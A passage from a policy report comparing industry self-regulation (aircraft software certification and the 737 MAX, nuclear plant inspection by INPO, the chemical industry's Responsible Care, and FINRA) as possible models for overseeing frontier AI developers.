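| Chipmakers | New chips | They cannot take back chips they have already sold |
| App stores | Access to phone users | Users can still reach a model through a website |
| Large buyers | Contracts | Developers can sell to someone else |

Cloud providers are in the strongest position, because they could act before a developer finishes a model and suspend service later. But Google develops its own models in its own data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic and OpenAI. A provider would therefore have to discipline itself, a competitor or a company it profits from. Visa kept Heartland running because so many shops depended on it, and a cloud provider would face even more pressure not to cut off a model with hundreds of millions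 of users. Smaller penalties, such as limits on new computing capacity, would be easier to impose.

App stores and large buyers have less influence over training, but they could require proof that a developer has tested a model before they will offer or use it. This would work better if they all required it, because a developer could not avoid the requirement by switching to another store or buyer. But competitors that agree to exclude a developer could face an antitrust suit. The card brands may reduce this risk by writing their standard together and each enforcing it separately.

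The card brands could also use their contracts for other purposes. In 2026 Mastercard gave banks 72 hours to investigate merchants suspected of running scams, according to Equifax's *Beyond Compliance* (2026). AI developers that sell subscriptions are merchants too, so a card brand could in principle require them to follow a safety standard. But it would know little about AI and have no control over sales to businesses that pay by bank transfer.

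## Aircraft software: a standard enforced by the regulator

Airlines can't fly passengers in an aircraft that no aviation authority has certified, so a manufacturer has to satisfy the authority before it can deliver any planes, whereas card companies mostly check merchants that are already trading. For the software on board, manufacturers usually satisfy the authority by following DO-178C, a standard that industry and regulators wrote together. The standard has a strong safety record, but it relies on earlier judgements about what the software should do and how dangerous a failure would be, and on the Boeing 737 MAX those judgements were wrong.

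### An acceptable means of compliance

RTCA, a US non-profit, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publish the same aircraft software standard under two names, DO-178C and ED-12C. Holloway and Graydon trace its history in *Explicate ’78* (2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The first version appeared in 1982, and a complete rewrite followed in 1992. A joint committee took from March 2005 to November 2011 to produce the current version, even though its instructions were to update the old text and stay compatible with it wherever possible.

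No US regulation requires DO-178C. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the standard is an acceptable means of showing compliance with the safety regulations, "but not the only means". A company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The matching document from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *AMC 20-115D* (2017), allows an alternative only if it is equally safe and EASA approves it. The arrangement resembles the EU's presumption of conformity. Few companies want to spend years persuading a regulator to accept their own method, so a voluntary standard has become close to compulsory.

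The FAA approves software only as part of a particular product, so a supplier cannot get an operating system certified once for use in every aircraft. The FAA can ask to see any of the development records. A company that changes approved software must analyse what the change affects and repeat the relevant checks.

### Five levels of software

How much work DO-178C requires depends on the worst thing that could happen if the software went wrong:

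| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some passengers, or a crew barely able to cope | 69 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, or a routine change of flight plan | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

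An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the software's detailed requirements are accurate and consistent. The developer chooses how to show it.

Aviation rules also limit how often a system may fail. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, pairs level A with at most one failure in a billion flight hours, level B with one in ten million and level C with one in 100,000. Nobody can confirm the level A rate by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. DO-178C therefore requires evidence that people specified, wrote and checked the software as carefully as the danger warrants, instead of a measured failure rate.

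### From a hazard to a test

Ground spoilers are panels on an aircraft's wings that rise after touchdown to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. When a company writes the software that raises them, engineers first ask what would happen if the software failed. If the spoilers rose fully just before landing, the aircraft could drop out of the air, so the engineers classify the failure as catastrophic and assign the software level A.

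They then write a requirement that the software raise the spoilers only if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels, the wheels are spinning and the throttles are at idle. Programmers break this down into more detailed requirements and write code for each one. The company keeps a record linking every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement, so an auditor can check why any line of code is there.

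Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, every decision in the code must also come out both ways. Level A adds a third criterion, under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the spoilers, four tests are enough:

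| Test | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Throttles at idle | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Raise |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Do not raise |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Do not raise |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Do not raise |

Tests 1 and 2 would satisfy the level B criterion. But if a programmer had typed "or" in place of the second "and", the spoilers would rise whenever the weight was on the wheels and either of the other conditions held. The software would still pass tests 1 and 2, but it would fail tests 3 and 4. For a decision with ten conditions, the level A criterion may need as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

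If the tests never reach some part of the code, the company has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code serves no purpose. For many objectives at level A, someone other than the author must check the work. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from another maker of testing tools, says this separation applies to reviews, analysis, tests and coverage measurements.

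### What it costs and how well it works

Reliable public figures for the cost of level A are hard to find, because manufacturers rarely disclose what they spend. Cost was already a concern in the 1990s, when the FAA started a programme to streamline software certification. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports on a survey carried out for that programme. The number of objectives, which gives a rough idea of where the work increases, more than doubles between levels D and C. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it also requires stricter coverage and more independent checks.

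Companies also report that some assessors demand much more work than others. Holloway and Graydon suggest this is partly because DO-178C rarely explains what its objectives are for. When the committee tried to write a full rationale, its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed about why, and about which levels each should apply to. A committee can evidently produce a detailed and useful standard without settling such questions, but assessors then have to settle them case by case.

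*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. This record is impressive, but the standard isn't the only reason for it. Aircraft also have backup systems, trained pilots and regular maintenance, and there is no comparable fleet with uncertified software to measure the standard's effect against. The record also excludes accidents without a crash. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings that the flight-control software failed to filter out. The aircraft pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people.

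The record also excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, because the software met its requirements. Holloway and Graydon had pointed out this limit before either crash. DO-178C takes the software level and the system requirements from a separate safety process. If that process assigns too low a level, the developer is more likely to miss critical errors. If it produces a dangerous requirement, a developer that follows the standard will implement that requirement correctly.

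### Employees who check for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers to set up units of their own employees to decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether designs comply. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members at the time of the 737 MAX, and an FAA office with about 45 staff supervised it.

Delegation has advantages. The manufacturer pays the salaries, and its engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider could. But these engineers depend on the company for pay and promotion, and an unwelcome finding can delay a product worth billions of dollars. The plants in Gujarat created a similar conflict of interest by paying their own pollution auditors. The conflict is stronger under delegation because the inspectors are permanent employees.

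### The 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

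Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. It assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, found that the pilots in the two crashes did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The faulty sensor had also set off several alerts at once, which Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had not reproduced.

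Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an analysis on a specialist blog, argues that the rating should have been at least "hazardous". On earlier Boeing aircraft, pilots could stop a runaway stabiliser just by pulling back on the control column, which triggered a cutout. MCAS overrode that cutout, so pilots also had to use the electric trim switches within the same three seconds.

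The rating mattered because US rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out MCAS's reliance on one sensor. Boeing had evidence that pointed towards such a rating. An exhibit from a U.S. House hearing, based on an internal Boeing document, was labelled "10 seconds catastrophic", referring to a simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

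Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The original version could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, and the final one by 2.5 degrees at low speeds. Key FAA engineers did not know about the change.

The Transportation Department's inspector general later audited the certification and concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The auditors also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that its guidance did not adequately address new technology in an existing aircraft model. This is more worrying than rule-breaking would have been, because better enforcement of the same rules might not have caught the error.

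In December 2018, between the two crashes, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded it. The US grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it moved the stabiliser among the safety issues. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column.

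In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. The grounding cost Boeing far more. Losing permission to fly is a much stronger penalty than the fines in California's SB 53, but regulators imposed it only after 346 people had died.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. The FAA cannot delegate its checks on new critical features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The agency must also approve the members of a manufacturer's compliance unit, and a supervisor who interferes with their work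 can face a civil penalty.

Congress kept delegation because replacing thousands of company engineers with civil servants would have been slow and expensive. Influence was also a problem outside the compliance units. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could return to service.

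The Department of Transportation inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. The auditors still doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious risk at Boeing's unit. An expert panel required by the 2020 Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against the unit's members.

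Frontier model developers already do most of the testing of their own systems, so an AI regulator would probably have to delegate too. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that the regulator should at least decide for itself how dangerous a failure would be, because a developer that makes this decision alone can make every later check less demanding.

### Why learned systems fit badly

DO-178C depends on people writing down what the software should do and linking each requirement to code. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, and that engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

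Coverage measurements, which reveal branches of ordinary code that no test has run, also become useless for neural networks. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100 percent coverage. A company could show its runway-detection network one photograph of a sunny airport and achieve full coverage without learning anything about how the network performs in fog.

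EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. EASA's guidance asks developers to show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate and to put bounds on its performance on new inputs. EASA will initially accept machine learning only at levels C and below. In one FAA project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing a method that needed more computing. Because the pilot makes the decision, the function was level D. Collins documented the network's design, training data, operating conditions and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence would show compliance.

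Both agencies limit the uses of a technology that nobody yet knows how to assure, while allowing low-risk uses that build experience. An AI standards body could do the same, but it would be harder because the same language model may write poems and run a company's computer network, while an altitude adviser has one narrow job.

### The unfinished machine-learning standard

EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering association, formed a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined whether existing aviation standards were compatible with machine learning. The committee then began drafting a new standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

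The draft adds a stage before DO-178C. Developers set requirements for the model, manage its data, train it and check the result. They then turn the trained model into ordinary software or hardware, apply the existing standards, and verify that the model still performs as it did after training. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects EASA to recognise the new standard as a means of compliance, much as regulators recognise DO-178C.

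According to the committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and only up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. It also leaves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to a second edition. AI companies use reinforcement learning heavily to train language models.

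Even this limited text has taken longer than planned. An SAE ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned at the time to publish in June 2026. Its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including worked examples, are due in June 2027.

Even if the standard is published, regulators may not accept it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. The FAA wants measurements such as the model's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. EASA's main worry was that the standard would arrive too late to support its own regulations, which are also unfinished. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*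 that the comment period for EASA's first proposed AI rules closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

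## Nuclear power and chemicals: industry inspection with and without penalties

Boeing's engineers checked aircraft on behalf of a government agency. US nuclear operators and chemical companies instead set up their own safety programmes, each after a disaster that damaged the whole industry's reputation. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Its inspectors visit every US nuclear plant, and a bad result can cost the owner money. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, followed a gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. For its first decade in the United States, it had no outside inspectors and expelled no members for poor performance.

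### Inspectors on loan from other plants

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island wanted strict government rules, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after the commission reported. Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously, according to INPO's own account in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants, published that report.

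INPO's 22 members provide most of its budget of about $110 million a year. Their dues depend on how many sites and reactors they have. The average is around $5 million, ten times the average fee at the Frontier Model Forum in 2025. The board that approves the dues consists mainly of the members' chief executives. INPO has about 305 permanent employees and borrows about 70 more from the industry for 18 to 24 months, much as SEMATECH did. It also expected to borrow 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

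In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described a full INPO inspection. About 20 people spent five to six weeks on it, including two weeks at the plant. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan, and the rest came from other utilities for that visit only. The team watched control-room crews respond to simulated emergencies, and the inspectors who had joined for the one visit took useful ideas back to their own plants.

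INPO still visits each plant about every two years, but since 2021 it has alternated full reviews with smaller visits. It may send a team of only four to a plant with a good record. Between visits, INPO monitors data that the plants send every month. If it sees a pattern of failures, it can issue recommendations that all members must follow, and its inspectors later check whether they have. In 2019, for example, it set a standard for preventing debris from damaging fuel rods, after visiting plants where rods had recently failed.

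### What a bad grade costs

INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain the grade right there. At the conference dinner, INPO names only the plants that earned a 1. In 2011 about 40 percent of plants had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4, which would be seven to ten of the 66 sites. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

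In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, seeing one another's contributions did not lead players to contribute more unless they could also punish. Plants with top INPO grades pay lower premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a policyholder-owned insurer that covers damage to plants and losses from interruptions. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it planned to replace INPO's oversight. The oil spill commission reported that no company had ever left, and that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover if one did.

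Because NEIL is a mutual, its members pay for one another's losses. Similarly, the US Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to help compensate the public if damages from an accident exceed the responsible plant's own liability insurance. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that this made the owners one another's insurers and gave each a reason to police the rest.

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for an insurer to base premiums on past claims alone, so NEIL also uses inspection grades as evidence of risk. An insurer of AI developers could use grades the same way, even without a record of AI catastrophes. But the grades would have to distinguish safer developers from more dangerous ones, and AI inspectors have much less operating experience to draw on than nuclear inspectors.

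INPO cannot order a plant to close because it has no legal powers of its own, unlike FINRA, an industry-funded securities regulator under government supervision. It can take a complaint to a member's chief executive, then to the member's board, and finally suspend the company's membership. The NRC can shut a plant. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure someone reports this to the NRC.

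That makes the NRC's own inspections important to the system. The NRC's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2025) reports that in September 2025 agency staff presented proposed revisions to the basic inspection programme, prompted by a new law and an executive order. If the NRC inspected less, the public would depend more on INPO, but the regulatory threat that backs INPO would be weaker.

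### Peach Bottom: two years of private warnings

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of INPO's influence in the 1980s. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to a board committee of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and rated the plant 5. Its rating improved to 4 in October 1986 but was back at 5 in September 1987. Pate described senior managers as defensive throughout. At a meeting in October 1987, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was listing all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

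By then the NRC had already closed the plant. The NRC learned in March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered a shutdown a week later, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The oil spill commission says INPO's concerns prompted the order, but both the NRC and Pate attribute it to the reports of sleeping operators. The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom was still operating more than a year after first receiving that grade.

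INPO had more influence on what happened next. In its first recovery plan, in August 1987, the company blamed mainly the plant's staff and managers. That month, Pate told the board committee that the company's approach had not fundamentally changed and any improvement was unlikely to last. When INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation, management at first refused, then let one INPO manager read the papers. The papers included reports of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

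In his January letter Pate recommended further changes and asked the company to share the letter with the NRC. The chairman and the president retired in March, and in April the new management submitted a revised plan that responded partly to INPO's recommendations. The company said the shutdown cost $58 million in 1987 alone. The NRC then imposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest up to that time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

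INPO was therefore able to take its concerns to the superiors of executives who would not listen. But it had warned those executives privately for more than two years with little effect, and the company replaced them only after the NRC stopped the plant from operating. According to an NRC assessment, the company produced a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding" from the agency and outside organisations.

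### Why INPO's effect is hard to isolate

US nuclear plants now run much more reliably than they did when INPO began. According to government energy statistics, they produced about 65 percent of their maximum possible output in 1978, the year before the accident, and 56 percent in 1980. The figure reached 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. At the end of 2024, INPO put the median plant above 93 percent on a similar measure that excludes losses outside the managers' control.

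Output is only a rough guide to safety, but other measures also improved. The oil spill commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and radiation accident rates at one-sixth of their 1980s level. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. INPO also says its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level is proving difficult.

No similar plants exist outside INPO to compare with its members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners more reason to keep reactors running. Large companies bought plants from smaller utilities, and several poorly performing reactors closed, which raised the average. The timing fits these explanations at least as well as it fits INPO's influence, since output in 1990, a decade after INPO's founding,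 was barely higher than before the accident.

In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gave the plants' own teams most of the credit and listed INPO alongside several other industry bodies. INPO probably helped, but the figures cannot show how much.

### Responsible Care without inspectors

Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership in October 1989. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose such codes in industries the public considers dangerous or untrustworthy. In US polls, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s.

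The association's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. A company could comply by redesigning its production process or just by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

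Antitrust law was one reason for this restraint. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a study for an Australian research council, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care and argued for regulating the industry differently.

### What King and Lenox measured

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the US programme had reduced pollution. They used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

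They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the amount of each that a company could spill before it had to report the accident. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each type of chemical production and each year, they then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit:

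expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

A facility's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus this figure, on a standardised scale. A paint factory that emits more than others of its size has a positive score. King and Lenox averaged each company's scores, giving larger facilities more weight. They then compared how much members and non-members improved from one year to the next, adjusting for their starting level, size, type of production and public visibility.

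| Comparison, 1990–1996 | Effect of membership on yearly improvement | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Members and non-members, by company | −0.045 | Yes |
| Each company with itself over time | −0.070 | No |
| Members and non-members, by facility | −0.021 | Yes |
| Each facility with itself over time | −0.009 | No |

Members improved more slowly than other companies in the main comparisons. The effect of −0.045 was modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself, only the few companies that joined or left during the period could show an effect. They therefore called the evidence for slower improvement weak, but were more confident that Responsible Care had not made members improve faster than other companies.

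Total emissions, which fell by nearly half across the industry over the ten years, show the same pattern. After adjustments, non-members' yearly rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher from 1990 onwards than in 1987–1989, while members' rate was only about 2 points higher. One possible reason is that Responsible Care drew public attention to companies that had not joined.

King and Lenox could not rule out some less damaging explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier in 1990 than competitors that underreported. If members were actually cleaner, they also had fewer cheap improvements left to make. The study measured only toxic emissions, although the codes also covered accidents, transport and workers' health.

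### Outside certification

By October 2002 the association, renamed the American Chemistry Council, had replaced the old codes with a management system. It had also introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle for its article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The council later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems too. Nick Basta wrote in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing* that the move to mandatory compliance and auditing was remarkable for a programme that may have begun as a defence against regulation.

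King and Lenox's study may have contributed to these changes. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report according to which their research directly helped the programme fulfil its promise. King also argues that effective programmes need some coercive power, clear and impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules.

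Certification meets the need for checks, but like ISO 14001, it mainly covers how a company is managed, not how much it pollutes. An effective test would compare how members' pollution and accidents changed after certification with how they changed at similar non-members over the same period.

In 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies of Responsible Care that tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. The first found that members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001, before certification became compulsory. The second found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. The program may therefore have worked much better against explosions and spills than against routine pollution.

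### Adverse selection or shared reputation?

One explanation for Responsible Care's poor results is adverse selection, in which a label that companies can get without proving anything attracts those with the most to hide. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both this and moral hazard, in which members make less effort because the label protects them from criticism.

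King and Lenox found that members polluted more than other companies of their size and type. But most of the 1990 members already belonged to a trade association, founded in 1872, when it made Responsible Care compulsory, so they had not chosen the programme for its label. Companies that joined after 1990 provide a better test of adverse selection, and they were also dirtier than those that stayed out. However, the companies that left were dirtier too, and King and Lenox saw no sign that clean members were leaving to avoid association with the rest. The slower improvement among members fits moral hazard better, since adverse selection only explains which companies join.

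INPO avoids adverse selection because every nuclear operator belongs to it, and a company cannot easily leave if it dislikes the result of an inspection. INPO limits moral hazard by inspecting plants itself, so a company cannot get the benefits of membership just by filling in a form.

The other explanation is shared reputation. If the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident, every company has a reason to help its worst competitor improve. This explains well why both programmes exist. Large, well-known companies that made mostly chemicals had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, and they were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Shared reputation also fits the difference between the two 2013 studies, because an explosion makes the news but slightly higher routine emissions do not.

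But both industries had a shared reputation, so that alone cannot explain why the two bodies worked so differently. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think, without reducing pollution. Besides a reputation, INPO's members shared insurance losses, and the NRC could close their plants. INPO had only a few dozen members, and they hardly competed with one another for customers when it began.

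Frontier AI developers also depend on one another's reputations, but they compete intensely, share no insurance fund and do not need a licence that a regulator could withdraw. Judging by these two cases, a shared reputation would be enough for them to found a safety body, but probably would not make them obey it.

### Candour and the public's right to check

INPO keeps its reports and grades secret. Its members agree not to pass them on, use them for competitive advantage or, if they can avoid it, bring them into lawsuits. INPO argues that employees would otherwise stop speaking frankly to its inspectors. This is plausible, since an operator is more likely to admit a mistake if journalists and lawyers will not read about it. Secrecy also makes it easier for a chief executive to admit a problem in front of competitors and accept their help.

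Because INPO's reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether it is doing its job. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. Outsiders can neither confirm nor refute these criticisms. King and Lenox needed the emissions data that factories were legally required to publish to show that Responsible Care was disappointing, and researchers cannot do a similar study of INPO because its grades are not public.

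Some people outside the member companies see INPO's findings. NRC staff can observe some inspections if the plant's owner agrees. In 2011 NEIL could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies. INPO now gives it copies of the full reports. The NRC also publishes its own inspection results, so people who live near a plant do not depend on INPO for all their information.

An AI inspection body could keep interviews and details of unfixed weaknesses confidential while publishing serious incidents, the results of standard tests and the number of developers at each grade. It would also need a rule for cases like Peach Bottom, such as telling the regulator about any danger left uncorrected after a fixed period, so that a defensive chief executive could not keep it private for two years.

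## FINRA: an industry-funded regulator under government supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates US securities brokers, the firms that trade shares and bonds for customers or for themselves. Like INPO, it is funded by fees from the companies it inspects. But FINRA can also fine and expel its members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026, as Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026).

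### Why brokers have to join

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required brokers to register with it. In 1938 Congress amended the Act to let brokers form associations to regulate themselves under SEC oversight. They founded one the next year, and it became FINRA in 2007, when it took over most of the New York Stock Exchange's work of regulating brokers. Since 1983 the Act has required nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to such an association. The main exception is for firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to.

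A broker that dislikes FINRA's rules or fees therefore cannot resign and stay in business. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports about 3,200 member firms, which employ about 630,000 registered people.

Under the Act, the SEC must approve most FINRA rules, and can add to or delete them on its own initiative. It also examines FINRA's budget, governance and pay, and Congress's auditor checks how well the SEC does this. A firm or person that FINRA has punished can ask the SEC to review the decision and can then go to a federal appeals court.

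In these reviews the SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty but cannot increase it, so the reviews protect brokers from a harsh regulator better than they protect investors from a lenient one. An investor who thinks FINRA let a firm off lightly has no right to appeal, although the SEC can bring its own case against the firm.

### The budget and one firm's bill

FINRA's operating budget for 2026 is about 11 times INPO's and 400 times what the Frontier Model Forum collected in fees in 2025. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) gives these figures:

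| 2026 budget | $ million |
|---|---|
| Regulatory fees from member firms | 1,089.2 |
| User fees, such as those for exams and registrations | 420.3 |
| Payments from exchanges and other regulators for services | 113.9 |
| **Total operating revenue** | **1,623.4** |
| Operating expenses | 1,224.1 |
| Technology and other projects | 140.0 |
| One-time costs | 94.2 |
| Added to reserves | 165.2 |

The budget provides for 3,812 employees, 13 percent fewer than in 2025, after a voluntary buyout and a merger of departments. FINRA says the cut makes it more efficient. It will take a few years of examinations and cases to see whether supervision has suffered.

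Three regulatory fees bring in most of the money. One depends on a firm's gross revenue, another on how many registered people it employs and the third on how much it trades. Suppose a small broker has revenue of $900,000, employs eight registered people and sells 10 million shares in a year:

| Fee | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income | Minimum charge | $1,200 |
| Personnel | 8 × about $230 | $1,840 |
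| Trading | 10 million × $0.0002 | $2,000 |
| Total | | $5,040 |

The $230 is the average that FINRA expects to collect per registered person in 2026, and the trading rate is an assumption. The firm's bill is 0.56 percent of its revenue, before user fees. FINRA's minimum has to be low because small brokers must join, whereas SEMATECH's $1 million minimum kept small chipmakers out.

Fees that follow revenue and trading are hard to predict. FINRA (2024) warned its members that spending would outgrow income and planned several years of fee increases, which it filed with the SEC. Markets then boomed, and FINRA collected more than it had forecast. It returned $50 million in 2025 and another $100 million in March 2026. It first gave each eligible firm its $1,200 minimum back, then divided the rest in proportion to the other regulatory fees each firm had paid (Investment Executive, *Brokers to get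 US$100-million rebate*, 2026). The smallest firms therefore recovered the largest share of their fees.

FINRA also holds reserves, which originally came from its predecessor's sale of the Nasdaq stock market. FINRA's board wants them to cover at least a year of spending. Reserves that large let a regulator take action against a big member without worrying about next month's dues, but a new regulator would have to build them up from scratch.

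### From a draft to a binding rule

FINRA's staff usually discuss an idea for a rule with committees of member firms and often publish a draft for comment. The board then approves a text and files it with the SEC, which publishes it in the Federal Register and invites comments from anyone. The SEC must approve the rule if it is consistent with the Exchange Act. It has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, and with all extensions the process can last up to 240 days. The committees writing Europe's AI standards had no such firm limit, though the SEC's limit doesn't cover the time FINRA spends drafting.

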